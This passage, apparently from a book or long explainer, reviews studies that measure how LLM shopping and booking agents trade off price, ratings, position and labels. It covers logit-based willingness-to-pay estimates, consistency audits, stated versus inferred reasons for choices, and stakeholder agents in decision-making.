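A traveller's request never covers everything. Someone who asks for a cheap flight that doesn't take all day has said nothing about stops, airlines or refunds, so the model has to supply those trade-offs itself. Researchers can measure them in the same way that economists measure people's. They vary the options at random, record many choices, and work out which trade-offs would best explain them. (Asking a model outright what the traveller would pay is a different method, which the next section covers.)

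### From choices to willingness to pay

The method assumes that each option has a utility with two parts. One part depends on the attributes the researcher varies, and the other, ε, is random and stands for everything else that affects the choice:

U = β_price × price + β_hours × hours + ε

The option with the highest utility is chosen. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) gives the standard result that, if the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^V, where V is its utility without the random part. This is the logit model, and the stock tournament's formula for first place has the same form. A program then finds the coefficients (βs) that make the recorded choices most probable.

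Suppose a model's choices among many random flights give coefficients of −0.02 per dollar and −0.7 per hour. Dividing the second by the first gives the model's implied willingness to pay, which is $35 to save an hour. For the three original flights, the formula gives B a 37% chance, C 33% and A 30%. Larger coefficients in the same ratio would mean that the model follows the same trade-off more reliably. If both were ten times as large, an hour would still be worth $35, but B's chance would be 67%, C's 24% and A's 9%.

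The random variation matters because attributes are often correlated in a real shop. Expensive headphones often have better ratings, and shops put popular products at the top of the page. A model that always picked the first product might then appear to choose by rating. Shuffling the products and varying their prices and ratings independently removes these correlations.

### Eight products on a page

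Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used this method in a mock online shop called ACES. Each page shows eight products in two rows of four. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and an instruction to choose something good for a typical person who has given no particular requirements.

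For each category, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page. They shuffled the products, multiplied each price by a random factor, changed the number of reviews, and moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars. They also assigned three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a warning that only a few items remained. The October 2025 version of the study reports detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

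The fitted model uses the logarithm of the price, so its trade-offs come out as percentages. It also gives each product its own constant, which absorbs differences such as brand and appearance. A feature that adds Δ to a product's utility offsets a price increase by a factor of

λ = e^(−Δ/β_price)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for an extra 0.1 stars is 0.491 and the price coefficient is −1.623, so λ is about 1.35. If a $100 product's rating rose by 0.1 stars, its price could rise to about $135 and the model would be just as likely to pick it. The table gives the price change that would cancel out each feature.

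| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| 0.1 more stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

All three models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as most shoppers would, but they weigh these attributes differently. When one lamp costs $100 and an otherwise identical one costs $150 but has 0.1 more stars, GPT-4.1 favours the more expensive lamp and the other two models favour the cheaper one. If a user gives no instructions about price and ratings, the trade-off between them therefore depends on which model the software uses.

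A model's preferences can also change between versions with the same name. Allouah and colleagues repeated part of the experiment after Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper both changed, although the products were the same. One fitness watch's share of choices fell by 25 percentage points. The model's slight preference for the bottom row also changed to a preference for the top row.

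### How much position matters

The top row isn't the only good place on the page. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, each should win 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply these chances for the best and worst places:

| Model | Best place | Chance | Worst place | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
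| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The position effect also appeared when the researchers supplied the products as a plain JSON list instead of screenshots, so it could affect a system like LISTEN, which sends items as text. With identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the first in the list about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The "Overall Pick" label had a larger effect in the list than on the page, raising a product's chance of being picked from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

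Other experiments have found smaller position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the hotel listed second 2.1 percentage points less often than the one listed first, and the hotel listed fifth 3.7 points less often. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when only a weak cue separated the products. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that position bias was low for most models and higher for people when the order was random.

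Reasoning seems to reduce position effects. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position effects at the moment of choice were concentrated at lower reasoning effort. Some models penalised products in the middle of the list, and higher effort reduced that penalty in all of them. The ACES models ran without extended reasoning, so their results may overstate the problem for a current model that reasons before choosing. They are more relevant to a cheap, fast model that has to judge hundreds of batches.

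### Seventeen models and pairs of products

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler comparison in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, using ABxLab, the MIT Media Lab's tool for altering web pages. They had 17 models choose between two products open in separate browser tabs. The products in each of the 50 pairs shared a category, and their ratings differed by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale and their prices by at most 50%. In some trials, one page carried an extra sentence, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. Thirty people each made 50 choices of the same kind.

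The results below are percentage-point changes in the probability of choosing a product. The second price column comes from a new set of pairs in which both products had the same rating.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
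| People | 5 | 9 | not tested |

In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the chance of selection by between about 30 and 80 percentage points. When the ratings were equal, price became the main factor in most models, but in Claude Sonnet 4 its effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. When the researchers made the prices equal too, the extra sentences had a much larger effect, with their average effect on o3 rising from 8 points to 48.

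This looks more like a list of priorities than a set of weights. A model with fixed weights would trade a slightly lower rating for a much lower price, so the size of each gap would matter. Cherep and colleagues tested six models on a wider range of gaps. Even making one product twice as expensive as the other, or rating it a whole point higher, usually had only a modest effect on the choice. The models responded mostly to which product was better on an attribute, and much less to how much better it was. The logit model in ACES assumes smooth trade-offs, so its price equivalents may not show this kind of rule. A traveller might accept a slightly lower-rated flight to save $10 and a much lower-rated one to save $300. A model that considers only which flight has the higher rating would choose the higher-rated flight both times.

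Order effects also grew as other differences disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first product it viewed 2 points less often in the original pairs, 11 points less often with equal ratings, and 47 points less often with equal ratings and prices. Most models favoured the product they viewed second. Breaking a tie by position does no harm if the user is indifferent between the two products. But products with the same price and rating can still differ in ways that matter to the user, such as comfort or size, and the model may be choosing by position before it has considered those differences.

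GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product about 90 percentage points more often in every version of the test. The products' ratings and prices had almost no effect on its choices, so a willingness to pay fitted to the choices of a model like this would be meaningless.

### Is it wrong to follow the ratings?

A model that has no information about the user's tastes has good reason to pick the higher-rated product. In these experiments, the models were asked to choose the better product, and ratings were among the few clues to quality. A human assistant with the same instructions might also pick the higher-rated product almost every time. The people in the comparison could also draw on their own tastes. If half of them disliked the look of the better-rated lamp, the average effect of ratings would be small even if each person took ratings seriously. With only 30 people, the 5-point effect was not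 statistically significant, so the true effect could be much larger or close to zero.

This reply justifies the direction of the effect better than its size. Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. They also cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which estimated that an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. A sales increase isn't directly comparable to GPT-4.1's exchange rate between stars and price, but it makes that rate look odd, since few shoppers would knowingly pay 67% more for a product with 4.6 stars instead of 4.5.

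The models were also unreliable when the higher-rated listing was clearly the right choice. Allouah and colleagues showed them eight listings that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose another listing 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. In their explanations, models sometimes treated the difference as insignificant or as a display error. GPT-4.1 can therefore choose a listing for an extra tenth of a star despite a much higher price, yet sometimes pass over the higher-rated listing when the rating is the only difference.

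It can also be reasonable for a model to respond to some of the extra sentences. The most effective one in the ABxLab experiments stated that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, which is useful information if true. A sentence stating that the product can't be returned is useful too. The "Overall Pick" label in ACES was assigned at random, but the models couldn't have known that, and on a real site it might reflect sales or returns. Choosing by position is harder to defend when the software has shuffled the list, because the order then contains no information about the items.

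### When a cue competes with the better option

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested cases where following a cue leads to a worse pick. Each question had a best option and several slightly worse ones. In the shopping questions, the best product met all the buyer's requirements and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added a false or irrelevant claim to one of the worse options.

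In the shopping questions, claims about popularity lowered accuracy most consistently, by roughly 20 percentage points or more in every leading model tested. Endorsements by famous institutions strongly affected choices between academic papers. Moving the worse option to the first or last place made little difference by comparison.

The size of the quality gap mattered a great deal. When the best job candidate led on two of three criteria instead of one, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 98% or higher whichever cue the researchers added. This is reassuring when one flight is clearly best for a traveller, but less so when someone is choosing from a Pareto-optimal set, where the best few options can be nearly tied.

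### What a hotel room is worth

A study of hotel bookings comes closer to the traveller's problem. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) described rooms at a Hong Kong hotel by their price and six other attributes. They combined the attributes into 480 possible rooms and paired these at random to make 240 choices. The model acted as an assistant who makes all the user's decisions.

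The researchers divided each attribute by its standard deviation before fitting the logit model, so they had to reverse that step to get a value in Hong Kong dollars:

WTP = −(β_attribute / β_price) × (σ_price / σ_attribute)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients are 9.94 for access to the hotel club and −13.25 for price. The standard deviations are 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms have, and about HK$566 for price. Club access therefore offsets a price increase of (9.94/13.25) × (566/0.5), or about HK$849 a night, in the model's choices.

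The table gives two values for each model, the second from repeating the experiment with the two rooms in the opposite order. The last column and the experiment's design come from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero and colleagues.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
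| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and club access and free cancellation much more. The guests' values are only a reference point, since another traveller could reasonably prefer free cancellation to a view. But some of the differences are large enough to matter. Rooms in the experiment cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so prices differed by at most HK$1,600. In the first run, Llama valued club access at more than that, so on average no discount in the experiment was large enough to make up for losing it.

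The logit model also includes a constant for the room listed second. Converting it into money in the same way suggests that listing a room first affected Llama's choices as much as a price cut of about HK$960 in one run and HK$660 in the other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the equivalent price cuts were about HK$100 and HK$150. Smaller models favored the first room more strongly, and Llama 3.2 3B always chose it. Reusens and colleagues left the smaller models out of their main results because the fitted trade-offs made little sense.

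Wording also affected the values. When the prompt no longer mentioned that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by roughly half for all three models. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some of this is reasonable, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one that might not serve any. But a hotel that writes more about its best feature could gain an advantage over one that describes the same feature briefly.

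ACES shows how this might work in a shop. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title using only its real features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. Three-quarters of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but one mousepad gained 22 points.

### Personas and past choices

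Reusens and colleagues then added information about the user. One persona was a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The other was a student travelling on the smallest possible budget.

With the business persona, the value of club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. With the student persona, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of cases. Gemini always chose it, so the researchers couldn't calculate any trade-offs for Gemini with that persona. The human guests differed much less by type of trip, with business travellers valuing club access at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411.

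These figures are more reasonable than they look. If the company pays the whole bill, the traveller has little reason to care about the price, so a very high willingness to pay is a fair reading of the instruction. "As budget-friendly as possible" is almost an instruction to choose the cheapest room. The price levels were also at least HK$400 apart, so the experiment couldn't show whether Gemini would let the student spend an extra HK$20 on free cancellation. The comparison with ordinary business and leisure guests is loose, because most of them presumably had neither an unlimited budget nor a minimal one.

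Past choices are less direct evidence of a user's preferences, and the models often infer too much from them. In one version, the prompt included three earlier decisions in which the user had taken the more expensive room. This multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and about 10 for Gemini. But three decisions between rooms with seven attributes fit many different sets of preferences. A guest who paid more each time may have wanted only the harbour view, in which case a model that infers a general taste for expensive rooms will spend the guest's money on features they don't value.

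Combining the business persona with the three expensive choices produced the clearest failure. Gemini's price coefficient became positive, meaning it was more likely to choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical rooms. For Llama, adding three cheap choices to the student persona brought most of its values closer to those of human leisure travellers. It valued club access at HK$181 and free cancellation at HK$164. Examples can correct an extreme reading of a persona or exaggerate it, and it is hard to predict which.

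### What the user's own words change

A clear request strongly affects these defaults. In the ACES experiments, when the request specified a budget or brand and only one product qualified, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it every time. They were almost as accurate when the request specified a colour.

The researchers also tested two additions to the general instruction. The first told the model not to be influenced by position, and the second repeated this and added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the price increase that would cancel out each advantage, calculated from the study's coefficients for the mock shop page.

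| Advantage and model | Original instruction | Ignore position | Ignore position, price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| Top row, GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Top row, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |
| "Overall Pick", Claude Sonnet 4 | +79% | +48% | 0% |
| "Overall Pick", GPT-4.1 | +64% | +39% | +1% |
| "Overall Pick", Gemini 2.5 Flash | +205% | +107% | +4% |

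Telling the model to ignore position helped only a little. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the change in the position coefficients was not statistically significant. Stating a preference about price helped far more, mainly because it made the price coefficient three to five times as large. The top row still influenced Claude Sonnet 4, but on a $100 product it was worth about $11 instead of $80. Tang and colleagues also found that warnings helped only partly. In their shopping questions, telling GPT-4o to guard against misleading cues reduced the loss from popularity claims from 19.5 percentage points to 8.5.

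A model can also give a stated preference too much weight. Cherep and colleagues gave six models short user profiles, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or a statement that the user distrusts expert recommendations. The attribute mentioned in the profile dominated the choice, and the others lost most of their influence. Telling the models that the user distrusts experts nearly eliminated the effect of expert endorsements, which is appropriate. But a user on a tight budget may still care whether headphones work, and a model that considers only the budget will serve that user badly.

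This suggests that users should mention every attribute they care about and say roughly how much it matters. "I'd pay about $35 to save an hour" is harder to interpret as an extreme preference than "I'm on a budget", though none of these studies tested profiles with an exchange rate. Unusual tastes may need even more emphasis, because Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cite evidence that models have particular trouble following uncommon preferences. This could affect the student who likes heavy headphones.

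### What shuffling can and cannot fix

Shuffling the items stops a seller from paying for a favourable position and, over many users, gives every item the same chance of a good one. But position still affects each individual choice. If GPT-4.1 sees eight equally good products in random order, each wins 12.5% of the time on average, but on a given page the one in the top left corner still has a 37% chance. The quality of a traveller's single booking therefore depends partly on the shuffle.

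Asking about a pair in both orders reveals the model's bias toward the first option but doesn't remove it. If flight B is better than flight C by $5 and the model treats being listed first as worth $100, it will pick whichever flight is listed first. The two answers will conflict, and the program will record a tie even though B is better.

If the model's answers vary from call to call, repeating the question can reveal a small preference. If option B has an advantage of 0.5 logits and position has no effect, the model picks B 62% of the time. If being listed first adds 2 logits to an option's advantage, the model picks B 92% of the time when B comes first and 18% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. The program then needs about two and a half times as many calls to detect the preference for B with the same confidence.

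Two orders are not always enough for a longer list. Reversing a list of eight moves the first item to last place, but it moves the fourth item only to fifth. Reversal works well if the advantage of a place declines steadily from top to bottom, as it roughly did for Claude Sonnet 4 in the JSON list. It works less well if a model picks middle items too often or too rarely. Giving each item every place once requires rotating the list through eight orders. For a batch of 32, the same method takes 32 calls, more than LISTEN-T's budget of 25.

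*A Cue's Hidden Price* notes that its balanced results summarise how models behave across positions and do not measure the strength of a cue without position effects. Even perfect balancing also doesn't remove effects that come from the item itself. A "Sponsored" label, a long description of the hotel club and too much weight on ratings have the same effect wherever the item appears. Software can delete labels and cut descriptions to a similar length before the model sees them, though this may remove something useful. Ratings have to stay if the user cares about them, so the request has to state how much they should count.

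## Whether the model's judgments fit one set of preferences

A program that ranks flights from a model's answers assumes that all the answers reflect the same preferences. Suppose one program has the model estimate what the traveller would pay for each flight and then subtracts the fare, while another has the model compare the flights directly. If the two sets of answers reflect different preferences, the programs can book different flights for the same traveller, even with the same model and request. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a similar conflict for models that grade text, where a response can score higher than another when each is graded separately but lose when the two are compared directly.

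Members of the LISTEN team audited six models for this problem in July 2026. Ford and colleagues asked for dollar amounts directly and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other, whereas Reusens and colleagues had inferred willingness to pay from a model's choices.

### Item queries and offer-pair queries

In the audit, an offer is an item with a listed price. An item query leaves out the price and asks for the most the user would pay. An offer-pair query shows two offers and asks how much the second one's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. An answer of $20 means the second offer is better by $20, since its price could rise by that much. A negative answer means its price would have to fall.

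If an item x is worth U(x) to the user and costs p, the offer's utility is U(x) − p. For a first offer of x at price p and a second offer of y at price q, the answer to the offer-pair query should therefore be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Ford and colleagues make no other assumption about U. Each item can have any value, so a model doesn't fail the audit just because its preferences are non-linear.

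Suppose two items have listed prices of $200 and $300, and the model's answers to the item queries value them at $350 and $500. By those values, the first offer leaves the user $150 better off and the second $200, a $50 advantage for the second. If the model puts the advantage at $20 when asked directly, the two methods differ by $30, or 12% of the mean listed price, but the second offer is better by both. If the direct answer were −$20, the first offer would be better by that method.

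This comparison is the cross-format test. A second test, the path test, uses only offer-pair queries. Suppose that, for a traveller who values an hour at $35, the model's answers put the move from flight A to flight B at a gain of $10 and the move from B to C at a loss of $5. Moving from A to C should then be worth $5. If the model's direct answer for A and C is −$10, it is off by $15 and makes A the better flight instead of C.

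A joint test uses all the answers at once. A program finds the value for each item that best fits the answers, then measures the typical error that remains:

T = √{(1/Q) Σ [Ȳ(c) − m(c)]²}

Here Q is the number of queries, Ȳ(c) is the model's average answer to query c, and m(c) is the answer that the fitted values imply. T would be slightly above zero even for a consistent model, because answers vary from call to call. Ford and colleagues therefore simulated consistent models with the same amount of variation and checked whether the observed T was too large to be due to chance.

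### What the audit found

The audit covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three statements of what a user wanted for each. For flights, one traveller mainly wanted a low fare, another a short trip, and a third a balance of the two. Each model answered each of the 300 queries 15 times, without seeing its earlier answers.

| Model | Joint test: groups failed, out of 9 | Pair and item answers disagree | Preferred offer reverses | Direct and path answers disagree |
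|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 85% | 13% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 77% | 8% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 83% | 2% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 65% | 4% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 88% | 10% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 42% | 2% | 6% |

A group is one domain with one utterance. The middle two columns cover 48 cross-format comparisons per model, and the last covers 96 path comparisons. A disagreement counts only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and a reversal counts only if each method clearly favours a different offer.

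No model passed the joint test as a whole. Qwen's answers varied more between calls, which made it harder to rule out chance as the cause of its errors, so its better results don't mean that its answers fitted together more closely. On flights, its average remaining error was $18.40, the largest of the six models. For one apartment utterance, Qwen passed with an error of $67, while Claude Opus 4.8 failed with an error of $28.

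Most disagreements were about how much better one offer was, and relatively few changed which offer was preferred. GPT-5.5's two kinds of answer disagreed in all 18 flight comparisons but favored different offers in only one. Across the six models, the preferred offer changed in 19 of 288 comparisons, and 12 of those 19 involved flights.

For flights, the average remaining error was between $8 and $18, or 2% to 5% of the typical price. Flight B beats flight C by $5 at $35 an hour, so errors of this size could lead a program to book C instead, but the traveller would lose only that $5.

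The errors were much larger for hotels, at 19% to 45% of the typical price, but the hotel test was unusual. It used three rooms that differed only in star rating and listed each at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so one offer was a half-star room for $1,000. The fit also had only three item values to adjust for 23 queries, compared with 19 values for 38 queries in each flight group, so it could account for less of the inconsistency. Ford and colleagues warn against treating the domains as a controlled comparison.

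The audit doesn't show why the two types of query disagree. The model may infer an item's quality from its listed price. For example, it may infer that a room is better when listed at $1,000 than at $100, even if the rating is the same. The assumption that an item's worth doesn't depend on its listed price would then be wrong.

The models' answers were also inconsistent when a comparison was broken into smaller steps. In a separate check, Ford and colleagues divided four changes in flight time or apartment size into between 2 and 16 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the answers for the steps grew from 8% of the price with 2 steps to 36% with 16. The other five models also had a larger gap with 16 steps than with 2. Four examples are too few to show a general rule, but a program that adds up many small trade-offs could accumulate a large error.

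These results suggest that a model's estimate of what an hour is worth could depend on how the model is asked for it, and so could any weights calculated from that estimate. The audit did not test the weights in LISTEN-U or the choices in LISTEN-T.

### A consistent order with inconsistent amounts

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found this pattern in twelve models that chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The models almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and they reliably rejected a portfolio that was worse on both measures. But moving a portfolio to another position, or adding a third one that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

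Buchanan and Foster conclude that this instability affects the actual choice only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. Ford and colleagues' low reversal rates are consistent with that conclusion. Such a reversal matters little if the user also values the options nearly equally, but it can matter a lot if the model is nearly indifferent only because it has misjudged what the user wants.

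Other tests suggest that even the order of a model's preferences can be inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on repeated comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule far more than chance could explain. They still broke it when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

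Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings of three flights a third of the time:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

If a model answers each comparison from one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, chosen at random with equal probability, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Each answer comes from a consistent ranking, but the majority answers form a cycle, which becomes clearer as the comparisons are repeated.

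This explanation often predicted new answers better than a single ranking, but several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. For four of the seven models, describing the answers about city populations took the equivalent of at least two rankings, even though only one order is correct, so the extra rankings there may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Choosing a flight by price and duration is closer to Buchanan and Foster's portfolios than to judging jokes, so a traveller may see fewer circles than these results suggest.

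### The reason a model names

LISTEN-U relies on the model's account of what matters, while LISTEN-T relies on its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether a model's account matches its choices. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all four. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

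Freedman and Toni fitted a logit model to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A leads on attribute f, and β_f is the attribute's weight, inferred from the choices. The attribute's contribution is β_f d_f, and the inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for safety and 0.9 for efficacy, β₀ is zero, and two drugs differ only in that A is one level safer and B is two levels more effective. Safety adds 1.2 in favour of A and efficacy adds 1.8 in favour of B, so efficacy is the driver even though safety has the larger weight. The formula gives B a 65% chance of being chosen.

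On 100 new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time. The attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. But the models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of its packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

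Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes, such as safety and efficacy, contributed almost equally, so either was a fair answer. The named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Extended reasoning raised the match for both GPT models and for Qwen on all three topics. The match fell for Ministral, but there the researchers had to switch to a separately trained version of the model.

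The attribute that the formula infers drove a choice is only an estimate, so Freedman and Toni also tested the effect of removing attributes from the prompt. In 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one the formula inferred, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36% of the time. The formula was therefore usually a better guide to what affected the choice than the model's own answer.

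In another version, the model scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. The choices implied by these scores were more repeatable than the direct choices, but the top-scoring attribute matched the attribute inferred to have driven the choice only 61.3% of the time.

This matters when a user tries to correct a pick. If the model says it chose a flight for its duration, the traveller may reply that duration isn't so important, but the pick may not change if the choice was really based on price. Applying the model's stated weights can also select a different flight from the one it chose. The study doesn't show which flight would suit the user better, since the stated weights could be closer to the user's request than the choices are.

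### Agents that represent stakeholders

When a decision affects several groups, software can give each group its own agent. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, published in October 2026, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues tested whether such agents supply usable weights for the criteria in a decision. In a simulated outpatient clinic, three agents represented patient intake, the doctor and the scheduler. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. Dividing each rating by the sum of that agent's ratings gave the weights.

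The agents' first ratings were sensible. When the clinic description showed a later time of day and more overtime, the agents raised their rating of overtime by 1.7 to 3.0 points. In all four versions of the description, each agent also gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other two agents did.

The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's ratings, and in a second they also exchanged arguments. A third version used no model and moved every rating 35% of the way to the group average in each round. The table gives counts of the results for three agents in four conditions.

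| Procedure | Role difference remains | Unclear | Role difference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents exchange ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agents exchange ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Discussion largely erased the differences that were the reason for having three agents. It also didn't reliably produce agreement, since the agents' weights moved further apart in the high-overtime condition. Averaging always keeps the differences, because it shrinks the gaps between ratings without changing their order, so its good result doesn't show that the original ratings were right.

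In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues inferred weights from choices. Agents representing patients, physicians and operations staff compared emergency department plans that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Each pair appeared in both orders, and with Qwen3.5 9B the agents chose the same plan both times for only 19% to 26% of pairs. A formula that always predicted the first option was right for 85% to 90% of new choices, and adding the waiting times and opening hours didn't improve its accuracy.

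The 27B version did better, but its patient and physician agents still chose the first option 82% of the time, and its operations agent 69%. The plans' outcomes clearly improved the predictions in only two of the six combinations of model and role. When one plan was better on both measures, the 27B agents always chose it. The 9B agents chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 tests, always when the better one was listed second.

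These are small models, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the emergency department tests. The results are a warning about using such models cheaply at scale, and larger models may do better. Easy checks aren't enough, because the 27B agents passed every test where one plan was clearly better but still depended heavily on order when the plans involved a trade-off.

### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

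If a model's answers support a range of weights, a program can take the whole range into account. Robust optimisation finds each option's worst score over all plausible weights, then picks the option whose worst score is best. When lower scores are better, the rule is

choose the x that minimises max_{w ∈ W} w · f(x)

where f(x) contains the option's rescaled attributes and W is the set of plausible weights.

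The table shows scores for flight A, flight C and the $260 flight that takes 4.5 hours, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The weight on price can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and duration gets the rest.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Score at a price weight of 0.6 | Worst score from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4.5-hour flight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

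The middle weight selects A, but the robust rule selects the 4.5-hour flight, which no single set of weights can select. If 0.6 is the right weight, the robust rule's protection leaves the traveller with a worse flight, one that scores 0.56 when one scoring 0.40 was available.

Boresta and colleagues compared the robust rule with one that used the average weights. The two rules led to different decisions in 10 of 16 outpatient cases and 5 of 6 emergency department cases. For the 27B patient agent, the robust plan cut the unit's opening hours by 18 a week and added about one minute to the average wait. Its score was 3.6% worse at the average weights and 8.6% better in the worst case.

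The count for the emergency department depends partly on how "average weights" is defined. The researchers simulated new choices from their fitted formula, estimated weights from each simulation and averaged the results. If the robust rule's decisions are instead compared with those based on the weights fitted to the agents' actual choices, only the three decisions based on the 9B model change.

For two of the 9B agents, the plausible weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1. The robust rule chose the same plan for both, as it would have for any agent with that range. This choice is cautious, but it uses none of the agents' preferences. A narrow range can come from a model that gives almost the same wrong weight every time. The right weight then lies outside the range, so the robust rule doesn't protect against the error.

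### People are inconsistent too

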